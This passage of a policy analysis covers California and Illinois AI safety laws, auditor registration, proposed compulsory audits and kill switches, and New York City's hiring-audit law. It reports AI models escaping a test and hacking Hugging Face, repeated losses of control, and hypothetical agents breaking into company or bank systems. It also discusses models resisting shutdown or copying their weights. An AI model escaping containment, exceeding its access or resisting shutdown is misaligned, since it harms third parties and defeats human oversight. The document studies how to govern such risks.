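Defenders of the state laws can answer some of these criticisms. The American Enterprise Institute report calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. In this attack, for example, OpenAI said the test environment gave its models no direct internet access. If California had required that precaution by law in 2025, OpenAI could have complied and the models would still have escaped. A company can revise its framework within days of such a failure, but a legislature may take a year or more to correct a statute.

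In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues base their defense on what they call an evidence dilemma. If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work. If they wait for better evidence, the public may suffer serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this choice by making companies explain their methods and report what goes wrong, so that legislators can write better rules later. Some of the people behind the report have since joined organizations with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports.

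This defense depends on the law collecting the evidence. In the most important case of its first year, California did not get the evidence through SB 53's incident reports. It came instead from Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack, OpenAI's published account, and the attorney general's subpoenas. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI and other companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A law meant to generate evidence should not rely so heavily on victims and others to volunteer it.

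Singer and colleagues largely accept this point. They say that California must ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents, and that SB 53 should not be the last word on governing advanced AI. Their argument is a good case for keeping a disclosure law and requiring companies to report more, but a weaker case for relying on disclosure alone, because some decisions about dangerous models may have to be made before the evidence is complete.

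OpenAI has voluntarily moved toward more disclosure. On September 16, it published a framework for disclosing incidents, promising to lean toward transparency even when an event's significance was uncertain. But the framework does not bind other developers, and OpenAI can change it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

States without a frontier AI law also responded to the attack. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states were demanding an explanation from OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company later that month.

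California sued OpenAI on November 16 in the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta brought the case under the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or many people. The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring. The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and had missed or ignored signs of escape. The May observations and the June 27 alert support this claim, though a court would have to decide how much OpenAI's staff should have understood at the time.

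The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, its blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the figure of more than 80 losses of control was higher than the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company would continue to work constructively with the attorney general's office. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta make his point about other labs credible, but they don't show why OpenAI let its test continue after the June alert or whether its earlier assurances about monitoring were accurate.

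The older laws may be more useful to the state here than SB 53. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models, and to give up any profits from unlawful conduct. SB 53 provides for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, far more than the $2,500 the state is seeking from each defendant for each violation, but those penalties would apply only if OpenAI had broken one of the law's specific duties.

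The complaint says OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If any of those policies were also in the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May, breaking them would violate SB 53, even if no one was hurt. To prove a violation, the state would need evidence of exactly what OpenAI had promised and what its staff did.

The suit weakens the claim that California can't act without stricter AI laws, because its general laws may cover dangerous testing that SB 53 does not prohibit. But Bonta filed it four months after the attack, and the state is still trying to learn how many incidents there were and what they involved. When the state sued, IBTimes UK noted that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance.

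## California's rules for AI auditors and its proposals for compulsory verification

Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors two months before California sued OpenAI. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 lets the state recognize those with proven expertise. Neither law requires AI companies to be audited. In November 2026, a state agency recommended making outside verification compulsory, which would require new legislation.

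### Registering auditors under AB 1405

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, applies to anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law, so it reaches well beyond frontier models. A firm that checks whether hiring software meets California's rules would probably have to register, but a team that only measures how well a model can hack probably would not, unless the test was used to show compliance with a law.

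California's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029. From that day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must pay a yearly fee and show their registration number in advertisements. The public can report an auditor's misconduct through the registry. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

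An auditor may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. Auditors must also turn down work if they have a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. A stricter earlier draft barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final rules apparently allow an auditor to apply for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

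The auditor must give the company a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed AB 1405. The digest mentions no duty to publish the report or send it to the state, whereas Illinois requires companies to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. Legislators also appear to have dropped a requirement that the agency keep certain reports while an auditor was enrolled and for 10 years afterward.

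Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules. California's accountancy board already regulates them and would investigate complaints about their AI audits. This exemption could matter a great deal, because the sponsor of the Illinois bill expected international accounting firms to do some of the audits there.

### Recognizing expert auditors under SB 813

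Registration identifies an auditor but does little to show that the auditor is competent. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, addresses competence through what his office calls a voluntary framework, in which an auditor can apply to the Government Operations Agency for recognition as an independent verification organization (IVO).

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires applicants to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. A company may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for withdrawing recognition from IVOs, for instance those that misrepresent their findings, keep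 poor records or have weak cybersecurity.

Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, and on any changes to its funding or governance that are relevant to its independence. It does not have to report what it found at a particular lab, so legislators could learn how an IVO tests a model's hacking ability without learning whether any model had failed.

BSA, a software trade group, argued in August 2026 that California should decide where independent verification is necessary before building a system to govern the verifiers. It also warned that the state might favor particular methods too early and lead people to expect companies to use an IVO even where other checks would work better. BSA (2025) had told a Senate committee that it opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization, supported both bills and called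 them complementary.

BSA is right that California set up a way to recognize auditors before deciding whom they should audit, but there are practical reasons for that order. Illinois required audits first, and trade groups complained about the lack of certified auditors. SB 813 could also give California some experience with IVOs before any lab has to use one. BSA's concern about setting standards too early is stronger, since SB 813 covers all AI systems and methods for testing them are still changing quickly.

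### What an audit would be worth in court

SB 813 offers companies a modest legal incentive to choose an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action."

Suppose a lab sells an AI agent that books freight. In June, the agent breaks into a trucking company's scheduling system to get an earlier delivery slot and corrupts its records, at a cost of $4 million. The trucking company sues for negligence, arguing that the lab did not take reasonable care. The lab replies that in March an auditor following a recognized standard tested the controls meant to keep the agent out of other companies' systems and found that they worked.

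The jury could treat the audit as evidence of reasonable care. But the trucking company might show that the lab released a more capable version in May, or that its staff ignored an alert the day before the break-in. The jury could then accept that the audit was sound and still rule against the lab. If the auditor had found the controls weak and the lab had done nothing, the trucking company would want the jury to see the report. The lab would not be liable merely for having had no audit, because under SB 813 failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability.

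The size of the incentive depends on how much the lab could lose. In a hypothetical case with $4 million at stake, a good audit that cut the lab's chance of losing from 40% to 30% would save it an average of $400,000, so a $1 million audit would not pay for itself. With $100 million at stake, the same audit would save an average of $10 million.

The incentive is therefore strongest for companies that expect many or large claims. It may add little to existing law, since a court might well have considered a careful audit anyway. It is also weakest where audits would be most useful, because a lab that suspects its controls are poor has a reason to avoid an audit that could confirm it.

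### Executive Order N-9-26

On September 18, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered the agency to carry them out sooner. His *Executive Order N-9-26* cited the recent intrusions by AI agents and apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

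| Task | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the application rules and criteria for IVOs (SB 813) | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Set up the auditor registry (AB 1405) | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |

The May 2027 deadline is for publishing the criteria, so the state will probably recognize its first IVOs some time later. Although a governor can tell an agency to work faster, the order does not appear to bring forward AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors. If so, registration would be optional for the registry's first 13 months. Labs looking for an auditor to meet the Illinois requirement in 2028 may find California's list of IVOs useful.

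The order also gave the agency until November 16 to consult national experts and report on the feasibility and likely effectiveness of at least four changes to state law:

- requiring large frontier developers to have an IVO on site for periodic audits and evaluations;
- requiring independent verification of companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, under standards that an IVO considers adequate;
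- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO checking regularly that it works;
- expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents.

Newsom's office described the second item loosely when it wrote that the state might require third parties "to write safety plans" for frontier companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). The order only raises the possibility of having third parties verify plans that the companies write. The difference matters because an auditor that wrote a company's safety plan would later have to judge its own work.

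### The November recommendations

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on November 18, went beyond the order's four questions. Four outside experts advised on it: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford University.

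| Subject | California law now | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Optional, though large developers must describe how they use outside assessors | Compulsory during training, development and deployment |
| Safety standards | Each large developer sets its own in its framework | The state sets a minimum |
| Auditors' credentials | Registration required by 2029; IVO recognition optional | IVOs need a state license, which the state can revoke |
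| Choice of auditor | The company chooses | The state considers assigning auditors itself |
| Incident reports | Due within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger; most kinds require past harm | Most due within 48 hours; loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt |
| Emergency shutdown | The state has no power to order one | The state can order one with immediate effect |
| AI that designs AI | No specific limit | The state can cap it |

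The legislature would have to act on every row of the table. Under SB 813, the agency can already write demanding criteria for IVOs, but it can't make a lab hire one.

#### Standards, testing and auditors

State standards would address the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which checks companies against promises they wrote themselves. For example, California could require an outside team to test each new model's hacking ability before release. A lab whose framework promised only "appropriate" tests could then fail an audit for doing too little. The order had suggested that IVOs decide which standards were adequate. Under the report's plan, the state would set the standards and IVOs would turn them into test procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which summarizes an Anadolu news agency account.

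The published summaries are less clear about who would have to meet the standards. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "all AI companies," which would include small start-ups that don't develop advanced models. UA.News describes a duty only on major developers of advanced models. The narrower version seems more likely, since the order's request was about frontier companies.

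IVOs would give the state unredacted findings, which Illinois does not require. Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, adds that companies would have to prove their compliance, and that a court could forbid further development of a model until they did. Wiblin hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours and campaigns for the plan. If his account is right, the proposal comes close to licensing, although a lab would not need permission before it started work.

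The report makes a weaker recommendation about who should choose the auditor. It recommends only that the state consider assigning evaluations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. If officials assigned the work, a lab could not punish a critical auditor by hiring someone else the next year.

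The report also recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, the state's planned public computing cluster. This would make audits more expensive, so a lab might buy a shorter one to save money. The state could prevent that by setting a minimum scope for audits. The report further recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which would close one of the main gaps in SB 53.

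#### Incident reports

With both changes to incident reporting, a lab would have two days to tell the state that its agent had escaped a test and entered another company's servers, even if the agent had done no damage. California's deadline would then be a day shorter than those in New York and Illinois.

#### Emergency shutdown

Each large developer would need a tested plan for shutting down its models, and an independent evaluator would check the plan. According to Wiblin, the company would have to look for ways the plan might fail, such as a model resisting or copying its weights to another computer, or an outsider getting into the shutdown controls. SB 1047 included a similar duty, but it did not let the state order a shutdown.

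The state could order a shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* describes the power as a backup for when the developer cannot or will not contain the danger. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate.

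Suppose a lab's coding agent starts breaking into banks through a web-browsing tool, and the lab refuses to act. If cutting off the tool would stop the attacks, the state could order that and leave the model running for the hospitals and schools that use it. If the agent kept finding other ways to get online, the state could order the lab to turn off the model. Neither order would stop a copy the agent had already placed on someone else's server. The power would therefore be most useful early in an incident, which is another reason to require fast reports.

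Officials would also have to decide with incomplete evidence. A mistaken order could cut off thousands of businesses for days before a court intervened, but requiring near certainty would make the power useless in an emergency. The right to a quick court challenge reduces the danger of a mistaken order only if a judge can understand the technical evidence in time.

#### AI that designs AI

The most novel proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Companies would have to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. SB 53 already requires quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, but not these figures.

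For example, a lab with 100,000 chips might use 30,000 of them for research that AI agents carry out. A 10% cap would force it to move 20,000 chips to other work, such as serving customers or running experiments designed by people. Deciding which work counts would be hard. An agent that speeds up a training program by rewriting its code is arguably doing AI research, but the lab could call it software maintenance. Wiblin accepts that the law would need a definition that companies can't evade by relabeling work.

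A cap on the share of chips used for AI-run research would also let their number grow. If the lab later bought another 200,000 chips, the same 10% cap would allow 30,000 for AI-run research, as many as before the cap. To prevent this, the state would have to lower the percentage or limit the number of chips.

### Responses from advocates, labs and industry

Safety groups welcomed the report. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "sharp and tightly focused on the most important things," according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsroom America also reports that Bullock described a ban on recursive self-improvement, which is stronger than the power to impose a cap that Newsom's office announced. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project urged the governor and legislature to act immediately. AVERI, a nonprofit that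 works on audits of frontier AI, asked Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Newsom's office collected these comments in *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), so they are a poor guide to how much opposition the plan will face.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has moved toward Newsom's position. In September, Becerra and his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, declined to commit to firm AI safety policies, including two requirements from Newsom's order, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). In November, Becerra said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and promised to act quickly once he takes office in January. Wiblin notes that Becerra endorsed state standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers but did not mention the cap on recursive self-improvement.

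The leading labs have supported similar ideas at the federal level. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for the government to have the power to halt development of models too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Amodei also wanted Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. The wait would delay AI-run research, whereas California's cap would limit the computing power behind it. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

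None of these statements was a response to California's plan, and a company can want a national rule but oppose the same rule in a single state. OpenAI asked in August for SB 53 to be strengthened, but its request was about monitoring and security, so it does not show that OpenAI would accept compulsory audits in California.

BSA's August letter came before the report, but its central objection still applies. The state would need to show that compulsory verification is necessary for each kind of company it covers. The recent intrusions make this fairly easy to show for labs that train and test the most capable models, but they do little to justify the same duty for ordinary business software.

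### The session that opens on December 7

Newsom said on November 23 that his administration had drafted a bill and wanted the legislature to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. Saxena reports that the bill would expand the state's AI safety protections. Legislators cannot introduce new bills until December 7, so there was no numbered bill to examine as of December 5.

That schedule would be hard to meet in a regular session. California's constitution generally bars either house from acting on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of the members agree to waive the rule. Without a waiver, neither house could act on a bill introduced on December 7 until January 7, after Becerra is due to take office. The rule does not apply to a special session, which Newsom could call before he leaves.

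The type of session also affects when the law would take effect. According to Wiblin, a bill passed in the regular 2027 session would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency bill takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, although a few defections could defeat a controversial clause. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. If a special session ended on December 23, the new rules could apply from late March 2027, before the agency's deadline to publish its criteria for IVOs. The state could then start receiving faster incident reports, but labs might have to wait for licensed auditors.

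Wiblin considers January 2028 too late because full recursive self-improvement might become possible by the summer of 2027. That forecast is uncertain, but the case for faster incident reports does not depend on it. Wiblin also expects companies to challenge a new law in court. They could argue that compulsory reports violate free speech, that California is regulating conduct beyond its borders, or that an immediate shutdown order denies them due process. The plan's provisions for judicial review and the least restrictive measure should help answer the due process claim.

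## Whether independent audits should be compulsory

The case for making AI companies hire outside auditors rests on four claims. Companies have reasons to understate the risks of their models. Outsiders need to see confidential material to check what companies publish. Companies can refuse or narrow a voluntary review. And accepting a review puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't accept one.

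Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Some of them work for organizations that could do the auditing, such as METR and Apollo Research. They want as many companies as possible to take part, but none of their eight recommended next steps is a general legal duty to hire an auditor. They rely on government purchasing rules, insurance and accreditation, so an argument for compulsory audits has to go further than theirs.

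### Testing the four claims

Sanders (2026) argues in *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* that the pressure on frontier AI companies to turn enormous investments into revenue creates tension between profit and spending on safety. Managers facing a release date may press the safety team to test less or approve a model early. Labs do publicize some dangers, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it warned that its models might soon help novices make biological weapons. But a general warning does a company little harm, while admitting that a finished model failed a test could delay its release. An outside check can help even at an honest company, because safety teams can also miss risks in good faith when members of a close-knit group keep their doubts to themselves, as they tend to do.

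Outsiders can learn a good deal by probing a released model, but they can't see how the lab ran its own tests, whether it left out bad results, or which models it uses only in-house. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that drove the Hugging Face attack, so no outside researcher could have tested it without the company's help. California's attorney general obtained a higher count of OpenAI's losses of control than the company had published, but only by investigating after the attack.

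Voluntary review has had some success. British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. However, Brundage and colleagues found that in late 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Those given more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Some companies did not name their evaluators.

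A legal duty to undergo audits prevents companies from refusing them outright. It does less to prevent narrow audits, because a company can treat the legal minimum as the most it will allow. Illinois law, for instance, requires companies to hand over documents but does not expressly let auditors test a model.

The claim about competition has the weakest support. A months-long audit might cost $1 million or more, though Brundage and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, hardly enough to make it fall behind competitors. The company could lose much more if the audit delayed a release by a month or made public a weakness that competitors had never looked for in their own models.

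Companies might pay for audits without a law if audits helped them compete by reassuring customers and insurers, just as manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to certify their products. But customers mostly pay to reduce their own risks. A bank buying a coding agent wants to know whether it will delete files. The bank has much less reason to pay for evidence that the same model can't help a stranger make a pathogen, since most of the victims would be other people. Market demand may therefore support audits of reliability but not of catastrophic risk, which is the subject of the state laws. This seems a better reason to require audits than their cost.

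### What different audits could detect

The value of compulsory audits also depends on what auditors can find. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves. The levels do not measure how safe a company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a lab's safeguards are terrible. At level 1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, while at level 4 the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat.

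| Level | Time and access | Could detect | Could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months; some access to the model's internal workings, test logs, decision records and staff | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results; a skipped release check | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
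| 3: high | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

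Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every company whose models are within a year of the best, and level 2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027, but only with heavy investment. Level 4 borrows from arms control, and they suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

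Deeper audits matter because an accurate finding about one system may not apply to the whole company. Suppose an auditor spends three weeks testing a lab's public chatbot and correctly finds that it refuses to help with hacking. The lab could still run an internal version without those safeguards, give the chatbot a web-browsing tool a week later, or keep its model weights on a poorly protected server.

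The Illinois audit does not fit neatly into the four levels because it covers internal controls and compliance, which call for evidence like that at level 2, but the law does not guarantee the interviews and model access that level 2 depends on. A careful auditor could discover that a lab had skipped a promised test, but would find it harder to tell that the lab had run the test badly, and harder still to detect a model that the lab had never mentioned.

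An embedded auditor, who works continuously inside a lab with access to its staff and systems, would come closer to level 3. Newsom asked in his September order whether California should place auditors on site. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* takes this as a sign that the state's current rules may be only a minimum. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, combines the two designs. It would require yearly audits of large developers and ongoing assessment of the very largest, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*.

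In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert. A yearly auditor arriving in the autumn could have worked out why from the records. An embedded auditor might have seen the alert the same day and challenged the decision while the models were still running. But OpenAI's staff could still have let the test continue unless the auditor could halt it or had to alert someone who could.

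### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City already has compulsory audits for some AI systems, though these are much simpler than frontier models. Under Local Law 144, employers may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

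The auditor compares how often the tool advances members of different groups. If it advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 21 of 100 women (21%), the women's "impact ratio" is 21% divided by 30%, or 0.7. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but this is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. The city requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

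Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied how employers responded. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited employers to correct errors. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Eleven employers had published both.

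The 95% of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it carries enough weight in a decision, for example by counting for more than any other factor, and each employer judges that for itself. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or uses no tool that the law covers. Their sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ among other employers.

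The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, so an employer's lawyers might well advise against publishing it.

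In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analyzed all 116 published audits they could find from the law's first 16 months and identified missing demographic data as a major problem. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. If the tool also advances 20 of another 100 applicants who did not state their sex, and all 100 are women, then it has advanced 65 of 200 women, or 32.5%, and the true ratio is 0.65.

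In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed published audits from 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same material. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of those calls never reached the responsible department.

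The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had forced it to rely mainly on complaints. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published by a consultancy that offers help with these audits, Timko and Schmidt report that the department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. But it declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found.

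Illinois's law avoids some of these weaknesses. It covers companies based on their computing use and revenue, and requires them to register and send redacted audit reports to the state. Frontier developers also control their own models, whereas many New York employers rent hiring tools and can't give an auditor the vendor's data. But Illinois, like New York City, sets no minimum level of safety and leaves much of the method to the auditor. Illinois will also need officials who can recognize a poor audit, whom the city apparently lacked or did not use.

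### Standards and the supply of auditors

TechNet complained that the Illinois audits would involve subjective judgments because there are no "established national standards, certifications, or clear regulatory guardrails", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

Supporters of audits concede much of this. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* names only one generally recognized framework for managing AI risk, a voluntary one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that no sufficiently detailed, universally accepted criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. Illinois tells auditors to work consistently with generally accepted auditing standards, but those cover how to gather and weigh evidence and do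 not define what makes a model safe.

An auditor can check whether a lab has kept a precise promise without such criteria, but needs them to judge whether the lab's safeguards are adequate. The state standards proposed in California would provide them. The American Enterprise Institute warns that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, and this applies to those standards too, so a state would do better to let an expert body update them than to write them into a statute.

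Giving auditors full discretion is also risky. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York City let auditors decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Many of the resulting audits had too many gaps to rule out a low impact ratio.

The supply of auditors, which trade groups also questioned in Illinois, is a more immediate difficulty. *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), a Korea Times opinion piece that praises the law, explains that large accounting firms know how to check an organization against stated rules but have yet to build expertise in frontier models into their methods. Specialist labs understand the models but usually test them instead of certifying compliance.

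A lead auditor could take responsibility for the report and hire specialists where necessary. The audits may not require many people at first. If ten companies each needed eight auditors for three months, 20 people working full-time could do all the audits in a year. Embedding auditors in the companies would require many more people.

The Korea Times piece also cites reassuring precedents from history. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when faulty wiring was burning down buildings, and the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 built a profession around corporate audits. These examples show that new kinds of inspection can develop. But the securities laws came with rules for auditors, while Illinois has ordered audits without creating a body to license or discipline auditors.

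### Cost, delay and leaks

The $500 million revenue threshold spares start-ups the cost of an audit, so delay is the stronger objection, though it applies only to some audit requirements. The newsletter Amuse on X describes an imaginary city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, a shortage that would have the same effect as a ban on building. If a lab needed an assessor's approval before releasing a model, a shortage of assessors could hold up the release. In Illinois, a lab may release a model before or during an audit, so a shortage would delay the audit or leave the lab without a qualified auditor, but would not hold up the release.

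Chamber of Progress objects that audits would expose sensitive systems, but that risk also depends on how the audits are designed. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues, and each additional person with access creates another opportunity for theft. An auditor who works for several labs might also carry ideas from one to another.

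These risks seem manageable for a document check or a level 1 test, because the auditor does not need a copy of the model's weights and can read confidential papers on the company's premises. At level 3, the auditor needs full access to every model, so a leak could do far more damage. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets evaluators run tests without either side revealing its secrets, but only on small models outside normal use. Because protection against leaks is least mature for the audits that could detect the most, there is good reason to try those audits on a small scale before requiring them everywhere.

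### Clean reports and paperwork

A favorable audit can make the public too confident. Under New York City's law, an employer could publish a very poor impact ratio and keep using the tool. Yet Gerchick and colleagues note that when the law took effect, some news outlets described it as making companies prove that their software was free of racial and gender bias. An audit of a frontier model would be even easier to misread, because few people could judge what the auditor had left out.

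The Transparency Coalition cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron, as evidence that auditors have a great deal to lose. But the risk to the firm's reputation did not prevent the fraud, and if an AI company's auditor failed in a way that helped cause a pandemic, punishing it afterward would do little to make up for the harm.

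Auditors can make their reports less misleading by stating the limits of their work. "We tested this version for three weeks and found no ability to carry out new kinds of cyberattack" is much less likely to mislead than "the model passed". Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its assurance level, what it excluded and which changes would make its conclusions out of date. This would help careful readers, though a company could still advertise only that it had passed. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, has said that third-party audits alone are not enough and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models, which is an argument for supplementing audits rather than dropping them.

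Even supporters of audits worry that labs will learn to produce the right paperwork. A lab could keep perfect records of weak tests, and its safety staff could spend their time preparing files instead of looking for dangers. An auditor can make this harder by rerunning some of the lab's tests, chosen without warning, and by trying to break the safeguards instead of reading about them. These methods require access to the model, so a law that guarantees auditors only documents makes a paperwork exercise more likely.

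### Relying on liability instead

A final alternative is to have the courts make AI labs pay for any harm they cause. Labs would then have a reason to find the cheapest effective precautions, and no official would have to choose a standard or license an auditor. This could work well for ordinary losses, such as an agent corrupting a customer's records, where the victim can identify the cause and the lab can pay.

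Liability works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a lab worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the lab can lose no more than its $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $500 million. A $1 billion precaution that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society but a bad investment for the lab. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but some insurers already exclude harm from AI because they know too little about the risk. Audits could give them better information.

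Lawsuits also depend on evidence that the company holds, and they usually begin after the harm. An audit can create a record earlier, and that record can help a careful lab defend itself. Illinois legislators kept the two remedies separate by stating that SB 315 does not give private citizens a way to sue, CBS News reports, although people may still have claims under other laws.

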